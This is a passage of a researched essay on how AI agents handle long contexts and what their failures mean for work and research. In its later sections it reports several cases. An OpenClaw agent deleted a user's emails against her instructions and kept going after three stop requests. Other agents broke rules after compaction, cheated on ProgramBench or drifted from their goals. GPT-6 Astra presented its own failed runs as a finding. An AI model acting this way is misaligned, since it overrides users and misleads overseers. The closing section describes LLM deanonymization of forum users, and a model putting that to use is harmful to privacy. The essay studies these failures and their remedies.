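| The same, with summaries | 62.9 | 60.2 | 46.8 | 16.2 | 17.6 |
| Context folding | 64.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 | 6.4 | 30.4 |

Every method did better than keeping the full history, with both models. Agents with the full history stopped too early, even though they had space left. Qwen3.5 has a window of 256,000 tokens, and its BrowseComp runs averaged only about 58,000. Agents with a shorter history kept searching and made about twice as many tool calls or more. Much of the gain may therefore come from searching for longer rather than from better use of what the agents had already found. Context folding was the best method for Qwen3.5 but the worst of the seven for GLM-4.7, which again suggests that methods the agent controls itself need a capable model.

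*Lost in the Maze* describes SLIM, a simple system that periodically summarizes the history and gives the agent separate tools for searching and for opening pages. This lets the agent scan results without filling its context with whole web pages. With OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, SLIM scored 56% on BrowseComp and 33% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It beat other open-source systems by 8 and 6 points, with only a sixth to a quarter as many tool calls.

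In LOCA-bench, the environment grows while the instructions stay the same. Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-Max on it with four methods, which all scored between 86.7% and 89.3% in environments of 128,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, the agent with summaries fell to 65.3% and the one that could retrieve old steps fell to 66.7%. Scroll scored 86.7%, and an agent that called its tools from Python programs scored 85.3%, one task fewer out of 75. On this test, nearly all of Scroll's advantage over the first two agents came from keeping bulky results out of the context in the first place.

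### Larger windows or better management

Developers could respond to these problems by building larger context windows or getting better at choosing what goes into them. The case for larger windows is strongest for loosely related information. If the Norwegian note is still in the context, attention can connect it to the failed test without the agent having to think of a search term. The other methods require someone to recognize the note's importance in advance, or the agent to look for it later.

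Some of the evidence supports this view. In Woolford and Suzuki's case, no form of compaction worked as well as leaving the history uncompacted. Wang and colleagues found that periodic summaries lowered DeepSeek-V4's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 56.6% to 42.0%, but Xia and colleagues found that summaries helped both of their models on the same benchmark. The two studies used different summarization methods, and DeepSeek-V4, which has an attention design built for a million tokens, may also have coped better with a long history. If so, summaries will become less useful as models improve. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on MRCR at nearly a million tokens also support this prediction.

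Other results favour better management. CarryOn beat the full history by a wide margin, and Xia and colleagues' agents gave up with most of their window empty. The software around a model, called its harness, can also matter a great deal. In Li, Xu and colleagues' *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna completed 44.3% of the software tasks in DeepSWE when it ran in Codex and 13.3% in Pi. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better in Pi, with 64.6% against 55.8% in Codex. The two harnesses also differ in more than how they handle history. When the researchers let a model revise only Pi's context-management rules, based on earlier runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose to 71.7%.

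Fox and colleagues' results support both sides. A large window is valuable to an agent that has no other access to its past, but much less valuable to one that can search a complete record. When the researchers made Codex compact at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the agent without a log got steadily worse, while the agent with PRO-LONG went from 41.2% to 44.3%, a change within the margin of error. When they cut Kimi K3's limit from a million tokens to 100,000, the agent without a log lost more than five points, while the score of the agent with PRO-LONG changed by less than 0.3 points.

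This probably holds only for information that the agent knows how to look for. In a game, it can search for the last time its score changed. The billing agent doesn't know that it needs a rule about Norway, so it benefits more from keeping the original text in its context window. At the cached price of Claude Fable 5, rereading the billing agent's 310,000 tokens would cost about 31 cents per step. A harness could keep the text in the window for as long as it fits and also store a complete log. An agent that works for weeks will outgrow a million-token window. After that, it can recover an old fact only if it thinks to search for it or if its shortened context contains a clue to it.

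## What the ability changes in paid work and research

Employees also have to recall old facts, some of which were never written down. An accountant at a billing company may remember a phone call from two years ago that settles how to treat a certain customer. How much a long-running agent can do in a job depends partly on how much of the job relies on unwritten knowledge.

### Newcomers and insiders

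A newcomer can do some kinds of work from a written brief. A freelance programmer hired to make the failing test pass would find everything they needed in the code, the customer table and the old notes file. Other work depends on months of conversations, decisions and unwritten habits. Suppose the repair reveals that several Norwegian customers have received wrong invoices, and the company has to decide whether to reissue them. The accountant may know that one of these customers nearly left after the last correction and that the finance director then promised to phone before sending another, but nobody would think to include this in a brief about closing dates.

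METR's tasks require little prior context, so a time horizon of a working week means a week of work for a newcomer. METR points out that most real work depends on previous conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with an existing code base. It also tends to involve other people and produce results that a program can't score. The agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) adds that most human tasks lasting months require collaboration, while none of its own tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person.

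Linking scattered information matters more in insider work than in work done from a good brief, because the brief's writer has already picked out the facts that belong together and dropped the rest. An insider has to notice, without being told, that today's request conflicts with something a colleague said in a different context.

Giving the agent all the company's documents would only partly solve the problem. If ten people each write 2,000 words a day, they produce 5 million words in a working year, or about 7 million tokens. That would fill seven context windows, so the agent would have to search for most of it, with the difficulties already described. Even a window large enough for everything would leave gaps. The finance director made the promise by phone, and no document mentions it. Other knowledge is in the documents only as a pattern. Hundreds of old invoices might show that the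 company always rounds in the customer's favour, although no sentence states the rule. The documents also include abandoned plans alongside the ones people followed, and often only those who were there know which is which.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers hand parts of their own work to agents, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how well this goes. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

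OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, explains how the company made such measurements for January to July. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a human and looked for evidence of success or failure. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This probably removed much of the work that is hardest to judge, so the success rates may describe the part of research that is easier to check. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention.

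Agents may have improved, but researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, and either could have raised the success rate from 23% to 46%. Suppose agents succeeded at 60% of monitoring tasks and 15% of coding tasks throughout the period. If monitoring grew from 18% of delegated tasks in March to 69% in October, with coding making up the rest, the overall rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large seems unlikely, and according to OpenAI's September report, researchers also delegated more higher-level and longer tasks, which should have lowered the rate. But monitoring was one of the categories that grew most between January and August, so part of the rise may well come from researchers learning what agents are good at.

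*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A training run produces numbers that show fairly directly whether something is wrong. Changing inference code may require knowing why earlier engineers built it as they did, though it may also just be harder programming.

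These success rates don't show how many failures happened because the agent lacked information or didn't link it. A researcher who steps in might be supplying a fact the agent never had, pointing out one it overlooked, or correcting a bad plan. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained mainly about poor research judgement and "AI slop". Even so, in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

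OpenAI's description of its progress fits the distinction between newcomers and insiders. In September it announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

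### Office work at Epoch and freelance projects

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks from five areas, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the researchers graded the results against the requirements they would set for an employee. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

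In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on those two newer models and four others. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

The standard is demanding because a task counts as ready for automation only at 100%. At 65%, Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work, and someone would have had to find and fix each mistake. Small failure rates also add up across requirements, as they do across the steps of a long task. A model that met each of ten independent requirements 95% of the time would meet all ten only about 60% of the time. A model can also reach the standard quite suddenly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and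 Epoch has partly automated that step.

Two of the failures suggest that missing documents weren't the main problem. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. It had chosen the budget itself, so presumably it had both the budget and the empty runs in its record and failed to connect them. In the other, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. The model had to work out the style from the examples. Hong and colleagues found more generally that models did worse when they had to pick up patterns from examples or use judgement.

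Freelancers are closer to newcomers, since clients usually give them a brief and some files. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test agents on real paid freelance projects. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

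According to a reader's comment on Epoch's October article, the work was below professional standard in 45.6% of the early failures on this index and incomplete or malformed in 35.7%. These categories describe faults in the work but don't identify their causes. An incomplete video could mean that the agent forgot part of the brief, which would be a failure to use its context, or that it couldn't operate the editing software. The speed of the improvement still matters to employers, because it shows that agents now do a substantial share of work that people used to buy from strangers.

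### How much a newer model speeds people up

Agents can also save time on tasks they can't finish alone, but METR's first experiment on this, with tools from early 2025, found that AI made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. The developers presumably had far more knowledge of their code than the tools did, so explaining the background and correcting the results could easily have taken more time than the tools saved.

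That result is out of date, and METR had trouble replacing it. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged the data from a second experiment unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the speed-up look smaller than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

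METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

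The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. The products may also differ less than the times, because the first few improvements to a slow script are often the largest and the second half of the session may have added little. The pilot didn't set out to explain the difference between the models, which could come from better linking, better ideas or fewer bugs. The task was a single script with a result that anyone could measure, so a newcomer probably knew enough to do it. The speed-up could be quite different for work that depends on a team's history.

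### Naam's argument about the gap

By METR's measure, the best agents can handle tasks that would take a person a working week, yet OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a few hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that forecasts based on the length of tasks agents can complete in tests therefore badly overstate what they can do inside companies.

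Naam mostly compares horizons at 80% success. For the test horizons, he uses METR horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models, these estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. For the strongest models on 1 September, the estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

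A rough calculation from OpenAI's October success rates gives a similar picture. If the two groups of tasks are treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (their geometric midpoints), a logistic curve like METR's through the two points gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 15 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is less certain because it lies far outside the data. A 40-hour working week is about 18 times as long as the 50% horizon. The gap is therefore large at either success rate, but choosing 80% makes it much larger.

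Naam considers three objections in an addendum: the Epoch index might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic might be far ahead of the companies that published data, and some real tasks might be impossible. The first has some merit, since converting a general score into hours adds error. But the gap also appears in the comparison at 50%, which doesn't use the index.

The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index, but Fable 5.1 tied with GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's office-work tasks. Naam criticizes Anthropic for publishing less internal data than OpenAI, which prevents outsiders from making the same calculation for Anthropic.

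Impossible tasks could distort the comparison a great deal. METR checks that people can do its tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a mistaken result. The agent in the earlier example had a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. If 15% of the tasks people gave it were impossible, whatever their length, it would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all tasks. With the same success curve, it could do that only on tasks of up to about 10 minutes. If more than 20% of all tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

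METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a ratio of 33 or 41 doesn't contradict its results on software tasks. The two sides may also measure human time differently. METR times newcomers, and it thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take. If an insider needed a third of a newcomer's time, measuring both sides in insider hours would reduce the ratio from 33 to 11.

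Naam's argument is strong against anyone who assumes that an agent with a one-week horizon can do a week of an employee's job. It is weaker evidence that agents are improving slowly, because OpenAI's internal figures also shift as researchers change what they delegate. Missing insider knowledge, unclear requests and poor judgement could each explain part of the gap. Rerunning failed tasks with a fuller brief from an experienced colleague would show how much is due to missing insider knowledge.

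### When the link is the product

In most jobs, linking information is a step towards something else, but in research the link can be the whole result. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), the information scientist Don Swanson compared two sets of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, makes platelets less likely to clump and relaxes blood vessels. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold, tend to have viscous blood, platelets that clump easily and vessels that constrict too much. Swanson hypothesized that fish oil might help these patients. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that it delayed symptoms in the cold for people with the primary form of the condition, which has no underlying disease.

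The reasoning has the same form as in the billing repair. Fish oil affects some properties of the blood, Raynaud's syndrome involves the same properties, and so fish oil may affect Raynaud's syndrome. But Swanson had no failing test to start from, and nobody had asked the question. There are also a huge number of possible questions, since ten thousand research topics make about 50 million pairs. Many of these pairs share some intermediate term without any useful connection. Someone has to judge which links are worth testing, and a laboratory or clinic has to test them.

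A close AI counterpart is Robin, a system of agents that the nonprofit FutureHouse described in 2025. Working from published research, Robin proposed treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by helping cells behind the retina clear away debris. It suggested ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma, which nobody had proposed for this disease. Human scientists ran the laboratory experiments, and the drug had the intended effect on cells. This evidence is at an earlier stage than the evidence Swanson's hypothesis eventually received, because it comes from cells rather than patients.

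OpenAI describes a team led by Derya Unutmaz that had worked for months on an odd change in immune cells. Given a chart from the team's unpublished work, GPT-5 proposed a likely mechanism within minutes and suggested an experiment that later supported it. The model combined a new, unpublished result with what it had learned in training. It didn't have to find two separate sets of papers, which is the difficult part of Swanson's method.

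Commercial uses of this ability can be more mundane. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business. The model read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments and designed a newsletter to tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects before the governments asked for bids. Each agenda is public, so sellers would be paying to have them gathered and connected. Mollick stopped at a demonstration and did not test the idea with customers.

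Mollick also had the model reconstruct a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, from student notes, letters and other scattered sources. Mollick checked the work, partly with other AI models, and found no major errors. The website covers 35 works and annotates poems with what Auden had written about them elsewhere. Yet when Mollick asked the model to explain why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it wrote confident readings of its own without considering Auden's views. The model didn't notice this problem until Mollick pointed it out, and then fixed it within minutes.

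## Risks when an agent loses track of instructions and facts

Mollick's model overlooked Auden's own views and produced some weak commentary that took minutes to fix. An agent can overlook an instruction just as easily, and if that instruction limits what the agent may do, the damage can be much harder to undo.

If the billing agent breaks its rule against changing invoices that customers have already received, there are at least four possible causes:

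- Later text outweighed the rule. The rule is still in the context, but hundreds of later steps are about correcting invoices.
- Compaction dropped the rule. The summary lists the goal and the changed files but not the prohibition.
- A stale note contradicted the rule. At step 60 the agent noted that the April invoices were still drafts. The company has since sent them out, but the note still calls them drafts.
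- The agent never connected the rule with its action. It ran a script to recalculate account balances, and the script also rewrites old invoices.

Repeating the rule can help if later text has outweighed it or a summary has dropped it. It doesn't help when a note is out of date, because the agent knows the rule but is wrong about the invoice's status. The agent needs to check the current status instead. If the agent doesn't realize what the script does, the only reliable protection is a check on the action itself, such as a billing system that refuses to alter a sent invoice.

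### The deletion of Summer Yue's emails

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source agent she ran on a Mac mini, had deleted her emails against her instructions. According to her posts, which Willison quotes, she had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked well on a small test inbox. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

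Her screenshots show that between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop. It kept issuing commands, one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

Accounts differ on how much email she lost. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

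Compaction is a plausible cause, but this is Yue's own explanation and may be incomplete. She had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but told a commenter that she might have missed one, which could have contributed. The lost instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored the messages she sent after the deletions had begun. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, commenters told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but all of her messages contained other words.

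### How often summaries drop rules

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and had to wait for approval before acting. The harness compacted the history at 100,000 tokens, and the agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not approve any deletions.

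The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but it deleted some in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the rule in 25 sessions, and the agent still deleted emails in 2 of them (8%). It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%), so losing the rule made a deletion much more likely.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found similar rates with seven other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. In each of nine tasks, the agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. In a sample of 81 runs, the rate was 0% when the summary had kept the rule and 40% when it hadn't.

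The quality of the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. The kind of rule mattered too. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one company, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules such as not disclosing personal data, which a model can follow without being told because safety training also covers them.

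Chen's summaries were unusually short, which probably exaggerates the problem. Cutting them from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7% to 28%, and a coding agent's summary can be much longer than 300 words.

Estimates of how many rules survive compaction vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 rules into long histories, and the summaries kept 17% of them on average. Most of the summarizing models were small, and many of the histories were separate conversations on similar topics joined together, so a rule stated in the first conversation may have looked irrelevant by the end. But even with 126 rules that people had written in real bug reports, no method kept more than 28.6%.

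*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher rate in real coding sessions between people and Claude Code, where 81% of the 269 constraints that users had stated appeared in the next summary. The summaries lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that an agent can continue without knowing what it mustn't touch.

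They also tested three models on ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program without seeing its source code. To prevent cheating, three rules forbid copying the original, forbid using the internet and require an original implementation. On average, the summaries lacked about one rule after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, even though the models were explicitly asked to include constraints. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries lacked 0.5 rules on average, GPT-5.4's 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex's 2.7. This difference between models may explain part of the increase in missing rules, because the two GPT models compacted often and probably wrote most of the later summaries.

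Agents began cheating on ProgramBench before the first compaction, so the missing rules didn't explain why they cheated. An agent may break a rule it still has, and losing a rule may not lead to a violation if the agent never has a reason to break it.

### Rules that remain in the context

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) studied rules that nobody had removed. In a simulated debugging session, the agent read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After a number of turns, the agent had to write a detailed report. In one version of the test, the harness also added 20 long tool descriptions, totaling about 10,000 tokens.

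With the added descriptions, Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 and in 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules. The contexts reached about 35,000 tokens, far below the models' limits.

Gamage attributes the decline to diluted attention. The difference may also arise because an agent that follows a requirement leaves examples of it in its own record. Each response that includes the incident number reminds the agent to include it in the next one, but a response without bullet points gives no reminder of the rule against them. Gamage tested only rules about style, so it's uncertain whether prohibitions with real consequences would fade at the same rate.

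An agent can also abandon its main goal, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio with a goal such as maximizing profit. The agents then received emails and news articles in favor of the opposite priority, cutting emissions, but no order to change their goal. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget spent on stocks that matched the goal, compared with a run without those emails and articles. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

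All four models, all from 2024, drifted. When the goal was profit and the prompt simply stated it, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A prompt that told them to pursue only this goal reduced the drift considerably. In another version, agents had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to the main one. They were worse at selling the stocks they had bought for the temporary goal than at choosing new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with almost no drift after more than 90,000 tokens.

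To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one token repeated to the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instructions can't be the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier messages with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such messages. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this conclusion weren't statistically significant.

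In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer models showed almost no drift under the same pressure. But when they took over after 30 steps from GPT-4o-mini, which had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a longer handover that involved a temporary goal. The others generally invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old holdings.

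Drift therefore probably depends less on the length of the record than on what the agent did earlier in it. A harness that switches to a stronger model halfway through a task may pass on the weaker model's mistakes. The effect also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered fully after taking over. This goal also shows that sticking to instructions isn't always desirable. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) examines software work and identifies accumulated context as one of three major factors in drift, along with pressure from the environment and how well the instruction fits the model's own values.

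Safety training is supposed to make models refuse harmful requests whatever else is in the context. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested this by adding up to 200,000 tokens of other text to such requests. Refusals became more common in GPT-4.1-nano, became less common in Grok 4 Fast, and stayed frequent in GPT-5. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also became much worse at harmless tasks, so some of the extra refusals may have come from confusion rather than caution. A model's refusal rate on short prompts is therefore a poor guide to its rate on long ones, at least for models of that generation.

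### Why these failures are hard to notice

An agent that has lost a rule usually keeps doing good work. When Salle and colleagues made Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 compact their context earlier and more often, the models' task scores barely changed. The agents could recover the goal and their progress from their files, but the rules were only in the context. A company that judges an agent by its finished work would see no decline.

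Each step can also be reasonable given what remains in the agent's context. In one of Wang and colleagues' sessions, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten. Someone who read only the summary and the deletions would find nothing wrong. The agent can't warn anyone, because nothing in its context indicates that a rule is missing.

Monitoring can give false reassurance if it checks only for required content. In Gamage's test, a check for the incident number would have found it in every response, including those that broke the ban on bullet points. Small trials can also give false reassurance. Yue's agent worked for weeks on a test inbox, presumably because the inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

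One easy check is to ask the agent to state its goal and rules, then compare the answer with the original instructions. Arike and colleagues asked each agent to state its goal at the end of its run, and the models that had drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal. This check wouldn't catch an agent that can recite a rule but doesn't recognize when it applies.

### What the remedies achieve and cost

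The simplest remedy is to restate the rules. When Wang and colleagues repeated Yue's rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Gamage also reports that repeating the rules before compliance falls restores it. Repeating a 47-token rule at each of the billing agent's 300 steps would add only about 14,000 tokens to a context of 310,000. But unauthorized deletions in 13 of 100 sessions would still be far too many for a real inbox.

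Harnesses can also keep rules out of the part of the history that they summarize. Chen calls this pinning: the harness stores each rule separately and puts it back word for word after every compaction. Pinning reduced violations from 30% to 0% and added about 47 tokens per compaction, and a pinned rule still worked among 15 others. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was simply in the context, so pinning didn't make them overcautious. Putting a rule in the system message, which many harnesses never summarize, worked equally well.

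Someone has to identify the rules first, and users often give them in passing, as Yue did. Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and copy any lasting rule into a register, which the harness added to each summary. The register captured over 90% of the rules. On a two-option test, where guessing would score 50%, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. However, the small model doesn't read documents or tool results, so it would miss a rule in a company policy file. It would also need a way to remove rules the user has withdrawn, or the register would itself contain stale notes.

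A file can serve the same purpose if the harness reloads it after each compaction. According to Tom's Hardware, Yue's agent wrote the approval rule into its memory file after the deletions.

All of these methods still rely on the model to apply the rule. Anand (2026), in *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules*, argues that companies should instead enforce important rules with ordinary software that checks each action before it takes effect. Anand, a consultant, offers no data, but the argument is sound for rules that a program can test. A check on the recipient's address works regardless of what is in the agent's context, so it covers all four causes. Yue's agent could have made its suggestions with read-only access to her email. However, someone has to write and maintain each check, and a strict one will sometimes block legitimate work. Programs also can't easily test a rule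 such as "don't upset customers who nearly left".

For actions like these, the harness can require a person's approval. Yue had asked for this, but only in an instruction that the agent could lose. If the software had held every deletion until she confirmed it, losing her instruction wouldn't have mattered. Neither Chen nor Wang and colleagues tested enforced approval, so its success rate is unknown. It also depends on how carefully people read what they approve. Early users of OpenClaw and similar agents told Goldman that they already spend much of their time supervising the agents. Breeanna Whitehead, who builds such systems for executives, recommends deciding in advance which tasks an agent can do alone, which need a quick review and which should stay with a person.

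An agent needs fewer approvals when its actions are reversible. An email agent could move messages to a holding folder for a month instead of deleting them. If it forgot a rule, the user would lose only some storage space and an hour spent sorting.

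## Risks when an agent connects what is scattered

An agent can do harm by connecting facts that people had reason to keep apart, as well as by failing to connect a rule with an action. Suppose the billing company lets an agent read its calendars, expense claims and chat messages as well as its invoices. The calendar shows that a manager is away every second Tuesday. An expense claim from one of those days includes parking near a cancer clinic, and in a chat message the manager asks how long-term sick leave works. Many colleagues may have seen one of these items without thinking about it. Together, the three items suggest that the manager is seriously ill, something the manager has told nobody.

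This is the aggregation problem: pieces of information that are harmless apart can reveal something sensitive together.

### State secrets and practical obscurity

Officials who protect government secrets have dealt with the problem for decades, under the names "mosaic theory" and "classification by compilation". An order for cold-weather clothing, a charter flight timetable and a cancelled sports day might together show where and when a military unit will deploy. US Executive Order 13526 (2009) lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that needs protection and that the separate items don't reveal. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of institutions that had taken part in a secret research programme, because an observer could use them to work out which researchers were involved.

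The argument is easy to abuse. The legal scholar David Pozen objected in 2005 that an agency could use it to withhold almost anything, because courts can hardly test a claim that an unknown adversary might combine an unremarkable document with other unknown documents.

Outside government, scattered information has mostly been protected less strongly, by the effort it takes to put it together. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could withhold a summary of a person's criminal record even though many of the entries were public somewhere. The separate court files had a "practical obscurity" that the summary lacked.

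Software that reads documents cheaply removes much of that obscurity. A collection of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs, and an official who reviews the documents one at a time never compares two of them. Human adversaries couldn't check every pair either. A model can take in thousands of pages at once and relate any passage to any earlier one. It will still miss many links between loosely related facts, but a few successes may be enough for someone hunting for secrets, who can therefore tolerate misses better than someone who needs a correct invoice.

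### Identifying people from scattered posts

Privacy researchers showed long ago how few facts it takes to single out a person. Sweeney found that postal code, birth date and gender were together unique for 87% of the US population. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same figure. Suppose a postal area has 8,500 residents, with ages spread evenly over 80 years. There are 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and gender, so the chance that none of the other 8,499 residents shares a given person's combination is

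(1 − 1/58,400)^8,499 ≈ 0.86

Such methods needed data in tables, such as film ratings or phone locations. Online posts are ordinary prose, which until recently a person had to read. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify people from such posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave an agent with web search a description of each person based on the posts. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and usually gave no name for the rest. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

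The researchers also tried the agent on people whose identities really were hidden. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent worked on 33 of these interviews and named 11 people. It was apparently right about 9 of them, although the researchers could check the matches only by hand.

A larger experiment by Lermen and colleagues shows more clearly what linking contributes. They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. They tested an older technique based on fixed attributes, such as city and employer, against a search for similar text, then added models that compared the most similar candidates in detail. The table gives the percentage of people each system matched correctly when it was set so that 90% or 99% of its proposed matches were right.

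| Method | Right 90% of the time | Right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attributes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Similar text | 26.3 | 4.4 |
| Similar text, then detailed comparison | 54.2 | 45.1 |

Resemblance was good for narrowing down the possible matches but poor for choosing one with confidence, which depended on weighing several small details together. Matching also worked better when there was more scattered material. In an experiment that matched people by the films they had discussed in different Reddit communities, the system recognised 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

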